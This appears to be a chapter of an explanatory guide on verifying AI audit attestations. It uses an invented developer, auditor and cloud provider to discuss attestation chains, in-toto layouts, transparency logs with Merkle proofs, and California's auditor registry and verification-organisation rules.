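The attestation has to identify the organisation in words. It should give Pellan's legal name and Legal Entity Identifier, the offices and teams covered, the version of the standard and the period examined. Larkfield can also hash the documents it read, so that Pellan can't later substitute a better release policy for the one Larkfield saw. It can hash its interview notes too and keep them confidential unless a dispute arises. Hashing a policy doesn't show that anyone followed the policy, so Larkfield would also need to examine a sample of release decisions and state how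 it chose them.

The wording of the period also affects what evidence is needed. Larkfield could support a statement about Pellan's procedures "on 29 May" by reading the current policies, but a statement that the procedures operated "from January to May" needs records from all five months.

Expiry is harder to handle for an attestation about a practice than for one about a model, because software cannot detect a change in practice by comparing hashes. Larkfield could list events that end the attestation early, such as a merger, a serious incident or a new release policy. The regulator would then depend on Pellan or Larkfield to report them.

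## How do chains of attestation work when each link has a different signer?

Larkfield's attestation depends partly on an accreditation body, which has vouched for Larkfield's competence, and on Pellan, which has told Larkfield things that Larkfield couldn't check. When signed statements depend on each other, every signature can be valid even though nobody checked an important fact. The regulator therefore has to work out which signer established each fact and which signers only repeated it.

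### Two chains in the example

Suppose the regulator also asks for an independent check of Pellan's compute declaration, and Larkfield does it. That gives two chains, both ending at the regulator.

| Chain | Signer | What it asserts itself | What it only passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Accreditation body | Larkfield is competent to do this kind of audit | Larkfield's account of its methods, where the body did not test it |
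| Audit | Larkfield (audit attestation) | Build 3.0.2 met the standard in the tests | Pellan's description of anything Larkfield did not see |
| Audit | Pellan (public claim) | Customers get the build that Larkfield tested | Larkfield's result |
| Compute | Chip maker | This chip is genuine and holds this key | Nothing |
| Compute | Ostrow | Pellan had these machines from 1 February to 30 April | The chip maker's certificates |
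| Compute | Pellan (compute declaration) | The chips performed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Pellan-3 | Ostrow's record of machines and hours |
| Compute | Larkfield (compute check) | The declaration agrees with Ostrow's records | The records, unless it tested how Ostrow produces them |

If Pellan advertises its model as "audited by Larkfield", readers may assume that Larkfield confirmed which build customers get, but only Pellan has said so. In the compute chain, 16,000 chips running for 89 days come to about 34 million chip-hours. Ostrow can vouch for the chip-hours, but the number of operations per hour comes from Pellan, so Ostrow's signature supports only part of the calculation.

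*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article by the Trusted Computing Group, a hardware standards body, describes the start of the compute chain. The chip maker certifies each device's key before shipping, and the cloud company checks that the device came from an approved maker and is in the right data centre. Customers can check the maker's certificate themselves, but they depend on the cloud company to report correctly which device is running their work. When the maker and the cloud company are separate, they would have to collude to deceive the customer. Customers lose that protection when a cloud company makes its own chips, as more cloud companies now do.

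Real chains can be longer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists dataset providers, model creators, fine-tuners and companies that compress models, each of which must sign for its own contribution. It argues that current systems cannot attest to the combination and also let a verifier check one component efficiently.

### Who examines the evidence, and who relies on the result

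Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out an architecture for hardware attestation with four main roles:

- The *attester* is a device, such as a chip in Ostrow's data centre, that produces evidence about its own state.
- The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce that evidence securely.
- The *Verifier* compares the evidence with known good values and a policy, and signs a result.
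- The *relying party* uses the result to make a decision.

Calling the RFC's Verifier the "appraiser" is clearer, because the party that relies on the result may be a different organisation. In the compute chain, Larkfield could be the appraiser and the regulator could be the relying party.

The roles roughly fit the audit chain, in which Pellan supplies evidence, Larkfield appraises it and the regulator relies on the result. But the accreditation body isn't an endorser, because it vouches for the appraiser rather than for the party supplying the evidence. In the RFC, the relying party needs a trust anchor for the appraiser and can also demand evidence about the appraiser before accepting any results.

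The RFC describes two ways for a result to reach the relying party. In the passport flow, the appraiser gives its result to the attester, which can show it to any number of relying parties. Larkfield's attestation reaches the regulator this way, through Pellan. Larkfield doesn't have to be available when the regulator reads it, but if another auditor wrote an unfavourable report, Pellan could withhold it.

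In the background-check flow, Pellan would send its evidence to the regulator, which would forward it to an appraiser it chooses and get the result back directly. This gives the regulator more control, but it also lets the regulator read Pellan's confidential evidence unless Pellan encrypts it for the appraiser. The regulator could also give Pellan the result to use as a passport elsewhere.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a relying party needs a trust relationship only with the appraiser, because the appraiser signs the result. But any mistake in Larkfield's choice of endorsers or known good values will also affect the regulator, so the regulator should ask which endorsers and values Larkfield accepted.

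A chip maker's certificate can show that a chip is genuine, but not that Ostrow owns it or that Pellan rented it. The RFC gives a similar example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Larkfield could store the keys of the individual chips instead of the manufacturer's key. It would then accept only those chips, but would have to maintain a list of 16,000 keys.

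Evidence can also be older than the signature on it. The regulator can send Larkfield an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and require a signed answer that includes it. This proves that Larkfield signed after the regulator chose the number, but an answer signed in September could still be based on tests from May.

The RFC describes a chain within one machine, in which each layer of software measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core. No layer may alter what the previous one recorded about it. Nothing measures the first layer, so someone outside the machine has to vouch for it. The same precautions make sense for organisations. Pellan shouldn't be able to edit what Larkfield signed about it, and the regulator needs a reason from outside the chain to trust the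 accreditation body.

### Specifying the required signatures in advance

The RFC doesn't specify which statements the regulator should insist on. The in-toto project has aostensibly separate component for that, called a layout, alongside the statement format that can tie an attestation to a model. The paper *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) explains why signing individual components isn't enough. Attackers once redirected people downloading the Linux Mint operating system to a modified disk image. Every package in the image was signed, but the attackers still gained control of about a hundred computers within a couple of hours.

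A layout is a signed file that lists the steps in a process, the keys that may sign each step and the number of signatures needed. It also specifies which files must pass unchanged from one step to another. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The recipient compares these records with the layout, and the check fails if a step is missing, the wrong party signed it or a file changed between steps.

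The regulator might write the following layout for Pellan-3. Denholm and Sarne are two more invented auditing firms.

| Step | Who may sign | Signatures needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the build | Pellan | 1 | Records the root hash |
| Test the safeguards | Larkfield, Denholm, Sarne | 2 | Same root hash; model passes |
| Export the usage records | Ostrow | 1 | Covers 1 February to 30 April |
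| Check the compute declaration | Larkfield, Denholm, Sarne | 2 | Uses the export that Ostrow signed |
| Release the model | Pellan | 1 | Same root hash as in the tests |

If Pellan wrote the layout, it could name its own staff as testers and every check would succeed. In-toto's specification assumes the author has chosen steps that give meaningful security, so the regulator should at least approve those steps. In-toto's *Layout Creation Example* recommends more than one signature on the layout, to limit the damage if someone steals the author's key. If the regulator doesn't know how Ostrow produces a usage export, it can let Ostrow define that part in a "sublayout", but it then has to trust Ostrow to choose sensible steps.

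Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past attacks on software supply chains and estimated that their three deployments of in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of those attacks. This is the designers' own estimate, and it concerns software rather than audits. A layout also can't detect an honest mistake by an auditor who follows every step.

*Atlas* (2025) builds on in-toto to track models through their development. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an automated gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a language model before release. The gate checks in-toto statements when they are present, so its operator also needs a rule for missing ones.

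### When someone reuses an old result

Companies often reuse earlier test results to avoid repeating every check after a small change. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets six conditions for doing this. The result must be a pass, recent enough, and signed by an authorised signer. The rules for the check and the intended use must be unchanged, and the hashes of all listed inputs must match.

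Software that enforced these conditions blocked eight of nine manipulations and faults. A simpler version, which checked that signatures were valid but not who had signed or for which version of the system, blocked three. Neither caught a change to an input that the policy did not list. Leaving the safety filter's hash out of Larkfield's attestation would be the same kind of omission.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects to see how often such omissions occur. Reusing results when their listed inputs had not changed avoided 83.4% of the work. But 3.3% of changes caused a result to be reused even though its code or settings had changed, and this happened in 31% of the projects. Automatically adding the code files that each stage imports to its listed inputs reduced the 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. The rates for company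 audits could be quite different, because the study used public projects and ordinary processing stages in place of audit checks.

Repeating a random sample of reused checks gives some protection. If auditors repeat 10% of them, an omission that affects 20 releases has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping detection. In the replay, however, sampling worked much less well than listing the imported files.

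### How reliable is a chain?

Suppose the regulator's conclusion depends on four signers all being right, and each is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four will be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). With ten signers, that falls to about 82%. Independence matters little for the four-signer chain, because the probability must be between 92%, if no two signers are ever wrong at once, and 98%, if they are always wrong together.

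A single weak link matters more. If one of the four signers is right only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 75%. Making one of the other signers perfect would raise it to only 77%, so the regulator should focus on improving the weak one.

Two auditors checking the same declaration are more likely to catch a false one if their errors are independent. Suppose Pellan has declared too little compute. Ostrow's usage export has a 90% chance of showing the missing work, and an auditor reading such an export has a 95% chance of noticing it. Larkfield alone would then catch the false declaration 85.5% of the time. If Denholm checked the same export, the figure would rise to 89.8%, and adding more auditors of that export could not raise it above 90%. If Denholm instead used independent records of the same quality, perhaps electricity readings, the two firms would catch the false declaration 97.9%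 of the time.

Requiring k signatures from n possible signers works best against separate failures, such as one stolen key or one absent auditor. Suppose each of three auditors has a 2% chance of losing control of its key and a 10% chance of being unable to sign in time, all independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge approval | Chance that an honest approval gets enough signatures |
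|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 72.9% |

Two of three looks like a good compromise here, but the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% if all three firms keep their keys with the same hosting company and that company has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes every key.

Co-signing also doesn't help if Pellan shows every auditor the same doctored records. An in-toto specification assumes that no two developers are "colluding (or deceived)". Even honest auditors may produce different files. Two firms compiling the same program can get identical output, but two audits of Pellan-3 might record 588 and 585 refusals. The layout should therefore compare the auditors' conclusions rather than the hashes of their reports.

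The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor could undergo one vetted audit that all cloud customers rely on, since auditing every piece of software is impossible. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also expose every customer to any mistake in the audit, and more companies citing it would not add evidence.

### Relying on another auditor's work

Larkfield might also hand part of the audit to another firm. For financial audits, the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies, sets rules for this in *AS 1206*. The standard took effect with changes to the rules on other auditors, which apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the CAQ (2024), a US auditing body.

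Under AS 1206, a lead auditor can divide responsibility with a second firm if that firm confirms in writing that it is independent, is licensed, and has followed the board's standards. The lead auditor's report must name the firm and state how much of the company it audited, for example as a percentage of assets. In the model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the second firm had reservations, the lead auditor normally has to mention them.

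The lead auditor must also make sure someone tests how the two parts of the accounts fit together. If the lead auditor has doubts about the second firm, it must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

A lead auditor can instead supervise the other firm without dividing responsibility. RSM's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors* explains that the lead auditor must then examine the other firm's skills and independence and inform it in writing of the risks the lead auditor has identified. *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, a statement from US Securities and Exchange Commission officials, describes "troubling instances" in which lead auditors gave unregistered affiliated firms a substantial role.

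AI auditors could adopt the same disclosures. Suppose Denholm audits Pellan's access controls, which make up 3 of the 12 requirements in a standard. In its attestation, Larkfield could identify those three requirements, include the hash of Denholm's report and state that its own conclusion on them depends on Denholm alone. The regulator would then know to check Denholm's accreditation as well.

Suppliers create a similar problem, since Pellan's controls depend partly on Ostrow's. *ISAE 3402*, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition (2022), is an international standard for auditing companies whose services affect their customers' financial reporting. It defines two ways to treat a supplier, which AI auditors could borrow. Under the inclusive method, the audit covers the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the supplier's services, but the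 audit excludes the supplier's controls. The auditor still examines how the company monitors the supplier, though that monitoring may only involve reading the supplier's own audit report.

In SOC 2 reports, which are common American reports on service companies' security, the audited company's management chooses the method, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). The audit firm Schellman recommends the carve-out method when the supplier might not cooperate fully. Ostrow is unlikely to let every customer's auditor inspect its data centres, so the regulator should expect many carve-outs.

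### Finding the gap between two audits

Suppose Larkfield's report on Pellan carves out Ostrow, and Ostrow has a report from its own auditor. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that a carve-out report must describe the types of controls the company expects its supplier to have. Ostrow's report should likewise list the controls Ostrow expects its customers to have. The regulator can compare the two reports line by line.

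| Control | Larkfield's report on Pellan | Report on Ostrow | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of model releases | Tested | Not relevant | Nothing |
| Protection of usage records from editing | Left to Ostrow | Tested for January to March | April |
| Removal of former Pellan employees' accounts | Left to Ostrow | Left to customers | The whole control |
| Security at an overflow data centre | Left to Ostrow | Carved out to a third company | The whole site |

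Each report may be accurate within its own scope, but nobody checked whether former employees could still use Pellan's accounts. For the overflow site, the regulator would need a report on the third company, and that report might have its own carve-outs.

Schellman also advises checking whether the supplier's auditor gave an unqualified opinion or found exceptions. Under ISAE 3402, a type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, and describes the tests. The regulator would need a type 2 report to rely on Ostrow's records for a three-month training run. In this example, the report ends before April, the last month of the run, so the regulator should ask for a supplement covering that month or treat that part of Pellan's declaration as unaudited.

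## What does a public log of signed statements add?

The regulator can compare only the reports that someone gives it. Larkfield could sign one attestation for the regulator stating that Pellan-3 refused 98% of harmful requests, and another for Pellan's insurer stating 91%. It could write an attestation in September and date it 3 June. It could also sign an attestation and later stop disclosing it. Each document would carry a valid signature, and someone who held only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

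A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signed statements. If verifiers refuse statements that aren't in the log, signers have to put their statements where other people can compare them.

### From signed statement to receipt

The IETF published RFC 9943, its general design for such logs, in June 2026. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation, in which someone checks that a document meets set conditions and then records it. Larkfield's attestation would go through six stages:

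1. *Signed statement.* Larkfield signs the attestation. The part of the header that its signature covers names the signer and the subject. The rest can be in any format, because the log operator doesn't have to understand it.
2. *Registration policy.* Larkfield, or a client acting for it, submits the statement. The operator verifies the signature and applies the log's published conditions, such as accepting only auditors on a national register.
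3. *Trust anchors.* The operator follows Larkfield's certificates up to an authority on the log's own list.
4. *Entry.* The operator adds the statement to the end of the log, after emptying the part of the header that the signature doesn't cover.
5. *Receipt.* The operator signs a proof that the statement is in the log. It must not release this proof before it has made the entry.
6. *Transparent statement.* Larkfield attaches the receipt to the attestation. The regulator can check the combined file without contacting the log.

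The policy and the list of trust anchors are also entries in the log. The operator may change them at any time, but outsiders can see each change, even if the operator loosens the policy for only a week to admit a friend's auditing firm. The operator must also keep enough information for outsiders to repeat the checks it made under the old rules.

How much a receipt tells a verifier depends on the log's policy, which may require only that signers authenticate themselves. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a verifier to check only the receipt, since the log's operator has already verified the signer's signature. A regulator that did this would be relying on the operator's trust anchors instead of its own, so it should check both the receipt and the signature.

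### Several logs, and later statements

Larkfield can register the same attestation with a log in each country and attach both receipts. The regulator needs to trust only one of the logs. The second receipt is a backup in case one log closes or verifiers stop trusting it. It also helps if someone steals one log's signing key, because the operator may then roll the log back to a point before the theft, which could remove legitimate entries made since.

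But more logs make it easier for a dishonest signer to hide conflicting statements. If Larkfield registers the 98% version in one log and the 91% version in another, somebody has to read both logs to notice the discrepancy.

Larkfield can't delete an entry, so if it discovers in July that a software fault inflated its results, it should register a new statement with the same signer and subject, which supersedes the first. Other auditors can agree to use the same subject identifier, so that a search finds their statements too. But the signer chooses the identifier, and a correction filed under a slightly different one would be easy to miss. A log for AI audits should therefore prescribe how signers write identifiers.

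The June receipt still verifies after the July correction, so Pellan could go on presenting the old attestation with its receipt and pass every offline check. The regulator has to look for later entries, and the log can't give it a short proof that there are none. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, Steele, Birkholz and colleagues mention data structures that can prove an item's absence, but the one they specify supports only proofs that an entry is present and that the log has kept its earlier entries. They also don't specify how an operator would revoke a receipt. So the regulator must either search the log or rely on someone who has read all of it.

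The log limits backdating because the operator records when it added each statement. An attestation dated 3 June but first logged in September would need an explanation. However, the log doesn't show when an organisation signed a statement, and entries may not be in the order they were signed unless the log's policy guarantees it.

### Checking a receipt by hand

The proof in a receipt depends on a *Merkle tree*. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Eight entries give eight hashes, which reduce to four, then two, then the root.

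RFC 9943 includes a sample proof with a tree size of 8, a leaf index of 7 and three hashes. Counting starts at 0, so index 7 is the eighth and last entry. If that entry is Larkfield's attestation, the regulator hashes its own copy and combines the result with the three supplied hashes to rebuild the root.

The real hashes are 256 bits long, so the table uses invented two-digit numbers and a toy rule for combining a pair. The rule is to multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 5, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The regulator's copy of the attestation hashes to 70.

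| Step | Regulator has | Receipt supplies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 (entry 7) | 38 (entry 6) | 3 × 38 + 5 × 70 = 464 | 76 (entries 6–7) |
| 2 | 76 | 71 (entries 4–5) | 3 × 71 + 5 × 76 = 593 | 11 (entries 4–7) |
| 3 | 11 | 84 (entries 0–3) | 3 × 84 + 5 × 11 = 307 | 16 (the root) |

The regulator then checks that the operator's signature is valid for a root of 16. The receipt doesn't contain the root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving it out so that verifiers have to calculate it, which prevents software from accepting a valid signature unrelated to the proof.

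If Pellan had altered the attestation so that it hashed to 71, the three results would be 81, 36 and 44, and the operator's signature would fail. With the toy rule, Pellan could easily find other numbers that lead to 16. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256, the hash function in the RFC's example.

Each supplied hash doubles the number of entries covered. Twenty doublings cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Without the tree, the regulator would need a million hashes, about 32 megabytes. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes.

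The tree size in a receipt also discloses how many entries the log held. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log used only for breach notices, where each receipt would reveal the number of earlier breaches.

### Has the operator rewritten the log?

By mid-July the log has four more entries, including Larkfield's correction, and the operator has signed a new root for all twelve. The regulator saved the old root, 16, and now asks for a *consistency proof*, which shows that the new log begins with the same eight entries.

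Here the proof is one hash, covering entries 8 to 11. If that hash is 52, the regulator calculates 3 × 16 + 5 × 52 = 308 and gets a remainder of 17, which should match the new root. If the operator had removed or changed one of the first eight entries, the new root would be calculated from a different old root. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't find a replacement for 52 that made up the difference.

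The proof is this short only because eight is a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the example of a log growing from three entries to seven, where the proof needs four hashes. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Consistency proofs don't detect *equivocation*, in which a log's operator shows different logs to different audiences. The operator could show the regulator a log that contains Larkfield's correction and show Pellan's customers one that doesn't, then add to each without altering earlier entries. Every proof would succeed for both audiences. They can expose the equivocation by comparing roots, because two different signed roots for the same tree size are evidence that the operator can't disown. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange "gossip" but don't specify how to do it, and they conclude that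 users have to treat each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

Outside witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting roots. If the regulator requires signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If it requires only two of three, one dishonest witness is enough to get both roots accepted. Regulators in different countries could each run a witness, which would need few resources because a witness doesn't have to read the entries.

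According to Laurie and colleagues, a log monitor must inspect every new entry in each log it watches. It can also confirm that the entries produce the signed root. Larkfield might run a monitor to look for attestations in its own name that it never signed. Finding such an attestation could be its first sign that someone has stolen its key.

### What happened with website certificates

RFC 9943 generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to the logs, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed timestamp. If browsers had enforced this rule in 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to publish each rogue certificate before using it.

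Public logging has since exposed certificates that authorities issued wrongly. In *Incident Report*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, Zhang (2025) reported that the authority Fina had issued several certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Three were still valid that day. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) puts the total at twelve, issued without the company's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them. Fina belonged to Microsoft's programme of accepted authorities, according to CyberInsider.

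About a year and a half passed before anyone publicly raised the alarm about the earliest of these certificates, and Cloudflare, which had the most reason to look for them, heard about them from outsiders. A log is of little use if nobody reads it. A log of AI audits should be easier to monitor, because there will be far fewer audits than website certificates, so one person could plausibly read every entry.

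RFC 9943 is stricter than Certificate Transparency about timing, because it requires a log to add an entry before issuing the receipt. A certificate log may issue its signed timestamp first and add the certificate later, within a set maximum delay. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use a bad certificate for up to twice that delay before it became visible, a gap that RFC 9943's rule avoids.

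### Audits that nobody registered

Birkholz and colleagues write that "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." A false attestation stays in the log under Larkfield's name, where a court or a future client can find it. That should deter an established firm, but it will do much less to deter one set up last month to sell a single favourable audit.

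Signers can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise verifiers to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This stops Pellan from using an unlogged favourable attestation, but it doesn't reveal an unfavourable one that Pellan withholds.

This can badly distort what the regulator sees. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit, and Pellan commissions three without telling the regulator. If the audits are independent, the model has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one. Pellan can then register only the passes, and the regulator sees no failed audits.

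Registering each engagement before the audit starts would make this harder. On 20 April, Larkfield would log a signed statement that it was about to test Pellan-3 against a named standard and would report by 15 June. It would later log the result, whether a pass, a failure or an abandoned audit with the reason. If no result appeared by the due date, the regulator could ask both firms why.

Certificate Transparency has a partial model for this, the *precertificate*, which an authority logs to announce a certificate before issuing it. RFC 9943 doesn't define an equivalent for audits, but it allows a registration policy to depend on what is already in the log. An operator could therefore refuse any audit attestation without an earlier engagement entry from the same signer on the same subject. Pellan might not have settled on a final build by April, so both entries would have to use the model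 line as their subject, with the build's root hash in the result.

Pellan could still get around the rule by paying for an informal trial run and registering an audit only once it expected to pass. It could also hire a firm that never registers anything, although a verifier that required receipts would not accept that firm's attestations. Some audits will end early for innocent reasons, such as an unpaid bill, and an unexplained gap in the log could harm an honest developer. Developers may also object that an engagement entry reveals an unreleased model. Even so, the rule seems worth having, because Pellan can now hide a failed audit simply by not mentioning it, and under the rule it would have to plan ahead.

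### Logging a confidential report

To register a report without disclosing it, Larkfield can sign and submit a hash of the report. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) includes an example in which the logged content is only the SHA-256 hash of a file, while the header gives the file's format and location.

Signing the full report but leaving it out of the submission doesn't work as well. Birkholz and colleagues noted in the previous version of that draft that the operator still needs the report to verify the signature.

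A hash can reveal the contents of a predictable document. If Larkfield uses a standard one-page form on which only the word "pass" or "fail" varies, anyone can hash both versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the form before hashing it prevents this. The header still names Larkfield and Pellan-3, so outsiders learn that an audit took place. RFC 9943 also warns that someone who combines a log with related databases could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

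If Larkfield logged only hashes, monitors couldn't tell a pass from a failure or notice two contradictory results. It would do better to log its short attestation in readable form and only a hash of the 60-page report. If it had to hash the attestation too, the regulator could still ask Larkfield for every report it had registered on Pellan-3 and check that the number matched the entries in the log.

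### What exists so far

No public log dedicated to AI audit attestations appears to be in operation, although *Attestable Audits*, the research design that tests a quantised copy of a model, includes a log for its own results. In *RFC 9943 : An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Bortzmeyer (2026) lists three implementations of the new standard, by Microsoft and the supply-chain companies DataTrails and Tradeverifyd, but describes none of them as a log for AI audits. An auditor could register statements with a general-purpose log if its policy allowed, but a regulator would have little reason to look there.

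Bortzmeyer also points out that RFC 9943 is an architecture, not a complete protocol, so programmers can't build compatible systems from it alone. SCRAPI, an API draft by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, supplies the missing part. It specifies how software submits a statement, collects a receipt and obtains a log's public keys. The latest version dates from 26 June 2026, and by 13 August it was in the queue for final editing before publication as a standard.

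Under the draft, operators should keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need them to check receipts, unless another archive does so. Anyone who holds a receipt must also keep the key needed to verify it. If Larkfield's attestation might be used in court in 2036, the regulator should save the log's key with the receipt now.

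## How can a verifier check that an auditor was entitled to sign?

A log operator can refuse statements from auditors that aren't on an official register, but a firm may have got onto that register just by filling in a form. The regulator needs to know who gave Larkfield its status and what they checked first. Official status for auditors comes in four main forms:

- *Registration* means that a firm has supplied the required information and appears on an official list. The registrar may not have checked whether the firm is competent.
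- *Licensing* means that an authority has given the firm permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal, usually after testing it against set requirements.
- *Accreditation* means that an authorised body has examined the firm and found it competent for stated work.
- *Designation* means that a government has chosen the firm for a role defined in law.

Names like "registration" and "licence" aren't a reliable guide to how a scheme works. California's ban on unregistered auditors will make registration there work partly like a licence, but the law doesn't require anyone to test applicants.

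### What California's registry will contain

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law, so an audit against a voluntary standard may fall outside the act. For example, if no Californian law required Pellan-3's cyber safeguards, Larkfield might not need to register to test them.

Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, an auditor must file the following with the state's Government Operations Agency:

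- its business name and contact details
- the Californian laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable

The auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency gives each auditor a registration number and publishes it with the filed information and a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The act doesn't require the agency to confirm the accreditations an auditor lists, so the regulator should check them with the body that supposedly granted them.

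The audited company receives a report that gives the scope, the results, the supporting evidence and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for any deficiencies. The report must also state whether the company followed its own safety rules, if these are within the scope, and identify anything the auditor couldn't assess. The signed and dated statement in the report covers only how the auditor worked. It would be the same whether the auditor found a dozen serious failures or none, so Pellan could truthfully advertise a "signed AB 1405 compliance statement" for a model that did badly. The act also doesn't specify a digital signature.

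The independence rules cover the firm and its staff. Larkfield may not audit Pellan if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although it may accept reasonable payment for the audit. It may not evaluate a system that it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who, as a Pellan employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job at Pellan during the audit, but they may once it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

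An accounting firm with a Californian accountancy permit can instead satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following its profession's standards and covering the required subject matter in its report. Its report may therefore look different from Larkfield's, and a missing compliance statement isn't by itself a sign of forgery.

Auditors must keep what they gave the company, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years. These records help a later investigation, but the auditor holds them, and the act gives outsiders no right to see them.

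The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, which any individual can submit through its website. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state's Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A firm can therefore stay on the registry for some time while the agency has serious doubts about it. Complaints against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation.

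The act doesn't require the registry to show past entries, and it doesn't specify what happens to a removed auditor's old reports. Someone who checks in 2031 might not find a firm that was registered when it signed in 2029. A verifier should therefore save a dated copy of the auditor's entry when it receives an attestation, and can also have the copy timestamped.

### The voluntary second tier

SB 813 lets the agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and supply documents that let the agency verify the application. Because the agency examines applicants, designation should be better evidence of competence than registration.

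The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses, which could expose an IVO's signing key.

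Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance, starting no sooner than a year after designation. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full version for five years. The act requires the agency to publish its criteria, but doesn't require it to list the IVOs that meet them. The agency would probably publish a list anyway, because a designation has little value if nobody can look it up.

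Neither act requires a developer to have an audit, but SB 813 gives developers a reason to commission one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A summary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor.

The summary describes IVO status as a tier on top of registration. But SB 813 doesn't list registration among its criteria, so a verifier should check the two separately.

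SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for example by counting earlier audits that meet the requirements of the same section. According to the summary on Mondaq, this "requires a gap analysis", a comparison of the earlier audit with the new requirements to find what is missing. The act doesn't use that phrase, but somebody would have to make the comparison. It is less clear which audits the provision covers, because the section is about designating IVOs, not about what an audit of a developer must contain. The agency will have to settle this in its rules.

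If the agency allows developers to reuse audits, an IVO should identify and date any older findings in its attestation, just as Larkfield would identify Denholm's part of an audit. Otherwise a verifier might assume all the evidence was new.

### When the rules take effect

The two acts set deadlines of 1 January 2028 for the IVO criteria and 1 January 2029 for the registry, but Governor Gavin Newsom brought both forward on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, and to establish the registry and start issuing numbers by 1 December 2027. The summary on Mondaq gives both of these 2027 dates for the opening of the registry, but only the December date is correct.

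The order leaves the date for compulsory registration at 1 January 2029. For about 13 months before that, the registry will be open, but auditors may lawfully conduct covered audits without appearing in it. The registry was not open in June 2026, when Larkfield signed, so a registration number on an attestation from that month would be an obvious fake.

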